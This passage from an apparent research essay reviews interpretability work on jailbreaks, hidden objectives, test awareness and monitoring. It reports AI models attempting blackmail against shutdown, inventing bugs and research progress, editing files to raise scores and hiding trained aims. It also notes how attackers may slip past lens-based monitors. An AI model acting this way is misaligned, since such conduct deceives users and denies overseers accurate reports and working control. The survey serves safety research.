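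The attackers in this study had far more information than someone who uses Claude or Gemini through a website. That user cannot see the activations or the probe's weights, and learns only whether the system blocked a reply. The company can also limit the number of attempts and easily retrain the probe when it discovers a new attack. A developer who releases a model's weights has none of these advantages, because anyone who runs the model can study the probe or remove it.

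## Can interpretability secure a model's reasoning?

Interpretability cannot yet secure a model's reasoning. Researchers can sometimes find a few internal changes that turn a successful jailbreak back into a refusal, and can read signs of deception that never appear in a model's replies. But they have mostly done this on cases they already knew about, and their explanations have seldom led to a working defence.

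### What securing reasoning would require

A probe or a steering vector can be useful even if nobody understands the model. Securing the reasoning itself is harder. For an assistant that reads an email containing a hidden instruction, the developer would have to

- find the computation that makes the assistant follow some instructions and ignore others
- notice when an email has diverted this computation
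- correct it, so that the assistant ignores the hidden instruction but still does what its user asked.

Success at one of these does not imply success at the others. A probe may detect an attack without locating its cause, and steering may restore refusals but make the model worse at following ordinary instructions, as CC-Delta did.

### Tracing a jailbreak with attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the computation behind one output. Its nodes are the features active on a particular prompt, and its edges show how much each feature contributes to later ones. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) compare the graph for a jailbreak with the graph for a similar but harmless prompt. They studied Llama-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, and trained transcoders to find its features. Transcoders resemble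 sparse autoencoders but reproduce the output of part of a layer from that part's input.

The graph's weights follow two rules:

edge weight = effect on the later feature per unit of the earlier one × strength of the earlier one

path weight = product of the edge weights along the path

Suppose a feature has a strength of 2 and adds 0.3 per unit to the next feature, so the edge between them has a weight of 0.6. If the edge from the second feature to the output has a weight of 0.5, the path weight is their product, 0.3. If a jailbreak raises the path weight to 0.75, the change is 0.45, or 1.5 times the original weight. Wagle and colleagues average this relative change over the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph and call the result path rerouting. The name is slightly misleading, because the measure covers only changes to existing paths and leaves out any new ones the jailbreak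 opens.

Only 4 of Wagle and colleagues' 30 jailbreaks succeeded. Path rerouting had a correlation of 0.46 with success, while three simpler measures, such as the number of features that weakened, had no significant correlation. The correlation came almost entirely from prompts that move by association from a harmless subject to a harmful one. Among 11 such prompts, the four successes all scored at least 0.88 for rerouting and the seven failures at most 0.67. But the researchers chose the dividing line using these same results and added one of the successes to the group by hand, so the separation needs testing on new prompts.

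They then tested whether the graphs had identified a cause, by switching off the three features that each successful jailbreak had strengthened most. This did not make the model refuse any of the four jailbreaks. The three features carried only about 15% of the activation that the jailbreaks had added, so the remaining features may have been enough to produce the harmful reply. A strongly active feature may also have little influence on the output. The paper's abstract refers to several models and to interventions that improve robustness, but the experiments cover one model and no intervention worked.

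The method also depends on comparing each attack with a similar harmless prompt. Wagle and colleagues analysed 500 further pairs in which the two prompts had unrelated subjects. The two graphs in each pair had no paths in common, so path rerouting was zero for every pair, including the 42 in which the jailbreak succeeded. A defender would therefore need a closely matched harmless prompt for every attack, and an attacker has no reason to provide one.

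### Turning a jailbreak back into a refusal

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, look for the smallest internal change that would have made a particular jailbreak fail. Their method, LOCA, starts with a plain harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak that gets an answer to the same request. It then copies parts of the activations from the first prompt into the second, a technique called activation patching. Each patch affects a single token and a single direction from a sparse autoencoder:

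new activations = jailbreak activations + (strength in plain request − strength in jailbreak) × direction

Unlike CC-Delta, which makes the same change to every prompt, LOCA looks for patches that suit one jailbreak.

It can't try every combination of token and direction, so it estimates the effect of each patch:

predicted change in mismatch = slope of the mismatch along the direction × change in strength

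The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply to each prompt. If the slope is −0.4 and a patch would raise the strength by 1.5, the mismatch should fall by about 0.6. LOCA applies the patch predicted to reduce the mismatch most, recalculates all the estimates and repeats. Recalculating avoids wasted patches. If two features both indicate that a request is harmful, restoring one may make restoring the other unnecessary, but a method that ranked every patch at the start might restore both.

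LOCA restored refusals on Llama-3.1-8B with an average of six to eight patches in the early layers. The average was about nine on Gemma 3 27B, ten on Qwen3-8B and twelve on Gemma 2 2B. At the best layers, LOCA succeeded on every jailbreak tested with Llama and Gemma 3. Two earlier methods often failed even with 20 patches.

In these results, a reply counts as a refusal if its first token matches the first token of the original refusal. This is a rough measure, because about 10% of successful jailbreaks on Llama produce a reply that starts with the same word as the refusal but then complies. For these jailbreaks, LOCA finds almost no mismatch to correct. Kumar and Ahuja therefore used a separate classifier to judge complete replies to 50 of the Llama jailbreaks, and LOCA again did better than the earlier methods.

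Some of the explanations are easy to understand. For one jailbreak asking for help obtaining illegal firearms, two patches at layer 11 were enough to restore the refusal. One strengthened a feature usually active after harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature usually active after requests for computer code. The jailbreak seems to have hidden a sign of harm and made the request look like ordinary programming. At layer 3, however, LOCA needed five patches, and the last one strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that feature.

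A patch can also restore a refusal without reversing what the jailbreak did, so a successful patch doesn't show that the jailbreak worked by changing the patched activations. One of Kumar and Ahuja's own checks adds to this concern. LOCA takes the activations for each token in the jailbreak from a matching token in the plain request, but it worked just as well when they paired the tokens at random. Activations from almost anywhere in a refused request may therefore be enough to trigger a refusal.

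LOCA finds a causal intervention for most of the jailbreaks tested, a clear advance on the attribution graphs, but it is not yet a defence. It requires the plain version of the request, and a system that had that version could refuse the request. A practical defence would also have to avoid interfering with harmless prompts, and Kumar and Ahuja leave its design to future work.

In a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues, models correctly represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks but complied anyway. A probe may detect the harm in such cases, but fixing the model requires restoring the link between recognising harm and refusing.

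### Searching for hidden aims

Researchers can investigate a jailbreak by comparing it with a request that the model refuses. A hidden aim is harder to investigate because nobody knows in advance which prompts will reveal it.

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, created a model with a hidden aim. They trained it to believe that reward models, the systems that score answers during training, have certain biases, and to exploit those biases without telling the user. For example, it tended to add chocolate to recipes. Three of the four teams that investigated the model without being told its aim discovered it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This shows that an audit can succeed, but four teams and one model are too few to establish which tools work best. The teams also can't repeat the search once they know the answer.

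AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent and tests it on 56 models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to admit it. The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and, in most tests, use one other tool. It then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

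| Tool added to ordinary chat | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Another model writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Another model varies the prompts, and the target writes the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
| Another model varies the prompts and supplies the start of each reply | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing system | 30.9% |
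| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Only the last tool in the table uses the model's activations, and it made the agent less successful. Steered models often produced confessions to faults they did not have, which led the agent to investigate false leads.

Other interpretability tools helped in some cases. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five interpretability tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model, although they did help with individual behaviours. For example, the agent discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with them, up from 1 without. Two tools that did not use activations raised this to 15.

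A tool can also find the right evidence without the agent understanding it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the known tests. A sparse autoencoder identified features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Better investigators might understand such evidence without any improvement in interpretability.

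The success rates don't measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none, because all 56 models had one. An auditor that makes ten guesses about an ordinary model might well report a behaviour that isn't there. The hidden behaviours may also be unusually easy to find, because training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave clear traces in its activations.

An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can look for such traces directly. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces a method that subtracts the earlier version's weights from the fine-tuned model's and isolates the strongest direction in the difference. The method reveals only what changed, so it would miss an aim that the earlier version already had.

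Discovering an aim does not remove it but can make removal easier, because a successful audit could provide the rough description of the behaviour that latent adversarial training needs.

### Reading the words a model is disposed to say

Auditors usually have to guess which questions to ask. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which instead lists words related to what a model is computing, whether or not the model goes on to say them.

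The lens measures how strongly a model's current activations dispose it to produce each word, either immediately or later. In simplified form, the calculation is

scores = U × J × activations

- J is a table of numbers for one layer. Each states how much a small change in one of that layer's activations affects one of the final layer's activations, at the same token or a later one, averaged over many positions in a thousand texts.
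- U contains the weights that the model normally uses to turn its final activations into scores for words.

Suppose there are only two activations, with values of 1 and 2. If the combined weights for "fake" are 0.5 and 1.5, its score is 0.5 + 3 = 3.5. If those for "soup" are 1 and −0.5, its score is 1 − 1 = 0. The lens would rank "fake" above "soup", even if the model's next word were "the". Averaging over many texts separates a general tendency to say a word from an effect in only one context. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and treats the activations as if they came from the last layer, so its results for earlier layers are often meaningless.

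At any moment only a few words have high scores, and Gurnee and colleagues call the representations behind them the J-space. In their experiments, models could report its contents, hold a concept there on request and use it in several kinds of reasoning. A model with its J-space suppressed could still write fluently but was much worse at complex reasoning. In a summary of the research, Anthropic adds that most of what a language model does, such as using correct grammar or recalling simple facts, does not involve the J-space.

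The method does not require access to Claude. *J-Space*, an explainer published on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. The example makes the technique easier for outsiders to check, but it does not confirm the results of Anthropic's audits.

### Does the model recognise the test?

Developers publish system cards, reports on how they tested a new model before release. The test results are hard to interpret if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better because of it.

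Gurnee and colleagues examined this in a simulated office where Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns from emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. While the model read the emails, the J-lens listed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the directions for words related to testing and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

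| | Original model | Test-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| States in its reasoning that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The model therefore behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Even so, the altered model still declined to blackmail anyone in 93% of runs, often because it judged blackmail to be wrong. Removing directions can also disturb unrelated computations, but the altered model treated the shutdown as a real threat in its written reasoning, which supports the researchers' account.

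This is a valuable use of interpretability because a conventional test would have shown no attempts at blackmail. The experiment identified a cause of the model's behaviour, but changing that cause made the model behave worse. The method is therefore a way to improve tests rather than to repair the model.

Internal evidence can also help explain an odd reply. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes an episode in which an auditing agent gave the model made-up search results about Anthropic closing its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented research progress instead. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to the search results, it listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model had apparently represented the results as a prompt injection, but it did not warn the user and gave false information of its own.

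The researchers found similar signs in episodes from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug and decided to invent one. The lens listed "panic" as the model changed course, and it listed "fake" before the model had written any word related to deception. In another, the model edited a file to improve a performance score, and the lens listed "manipulation". Because the researchers already knew the model had misbehaved, these cases don't show how often the same words appear when nothing is wrong.

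The lens has also distinguished models with planted aims from ordinary ones. In the model that Marks and colleagues created, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the 25 highest-ranked words even on unrelated prompts, such as a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the planted aim, and the logit lens did not detect them on either unrelated prompts or prompts that triggered the biases. But the researchers knew which words to count, whereas an auditor looking for an unknown aim would have to work out which of the many listed words mattered.

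### Changing what a model represents

Gurnee and colleagues also tried to correct behaviour by changing the contents of the J-space. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect on what it was doing, and trained it to answer with relevant ethical principles. They did not train it on how to continue the tasks. If the same representations support both speech and silent reasoning, this training should improve the model's behaviour even when nobody asks it to reflect.

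The model scored as more honest on two tests. In the first, it had to summarise work in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 0 means openly admitting that the bug was invented and 1 means presenting it as real. In the second, hidden instructions told the model to mislead its user, for example by exaggerating a legal risk. Its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, mainly because it more often refused and told the user about the instructions.

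To find out why, the researchers removed the directions for words related to ethics and reflection. On the first test, the trained model's score rose from 0.07 to 0.22, almost back to its original level, while the untrained model's score did not change. On the second test, the trained model's score rose only to 0.23, and the untrained model also became more deceptive. The new representations therefore explain most of the improvement on the first test but only part of it on the second.

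This study comes closer to a repair than either of the jailbreak studies, because it changed a model's behaviour as intended and traced much of the change to particular representations. But it tested the model's honesty, not its resistance to an attacker who searches for prompts that defeat it. We also can't tell from two honesty scores whether the training affected the model's other abilities.

### Written reasoning

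Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer. People can read it without special tools, and in the blackmail scenario the model often wrote there that it had recognised a test. But the chain of thought is text that the model generates, not a record of its computation.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions to test how faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Gurnee and colleagues found a related gap when they forced Claude Sonnet 4.5 to begin its reply by choosing an option it had earlier rejected. The J-lens gave "BUT" a high score, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option.

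A chain of thought can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there isn't one. It may also become less useful as models change. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become harder to monitor.

### Objections to relying on internal evidence

Sparse autoencoders, the most common tool for finding features, have often given disappointing results. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that they did worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful intent. The results from AuditBench are also discouraging. However, a probe requires labelled examples of what it should detect, whereas a sparse autoencoder can suggest features that nobody thought to look for. LOCA and CC-Delta both use this ability. The J-lens does not depend on a sparse autoencoder, so the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders are not a case against all internal evidence.

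A more general objection is that nobody has a correct account of a large model's reasoning against which to check an interpretation. Researchers can partly get around this by planting a behaviour themselves, as Marks and colleagues did, or by changing a representation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. But tools that work on one kind of planted behaviour can fail on another, as AuditBench shows, and a successful intervention may be only one of many that would have had the same effect. Training a model to produce reassuring readings may also improve the readings without improving the behaviour.

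These methods also have incomplete coverage. The J-lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly meaningless in about the first third of the layers. Attribution graphs leave even more unexplained. Wagle and colleagues had to add the transcoders' errors back in to reproduce the model's predictions accurately. Without these errors, when only the named features remained, the average divergence from the original model's predictions rose from 0.0014 to 47.

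Partial coverage can still be useful for monitoring. A J-lens reading requires little computation, so a developer could scan many conversations and send suspicious ones to a person. This could catch misbehaviour that uses representations the lens can read. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all strategic reasoning uses such representations, and they suggest that a sufficiently practised behaviour might bypass the J-space. This gap matters more when someone is attacking the model, because an attacker can keep searching until they find a prompt that works through computation the monitor does not cover.
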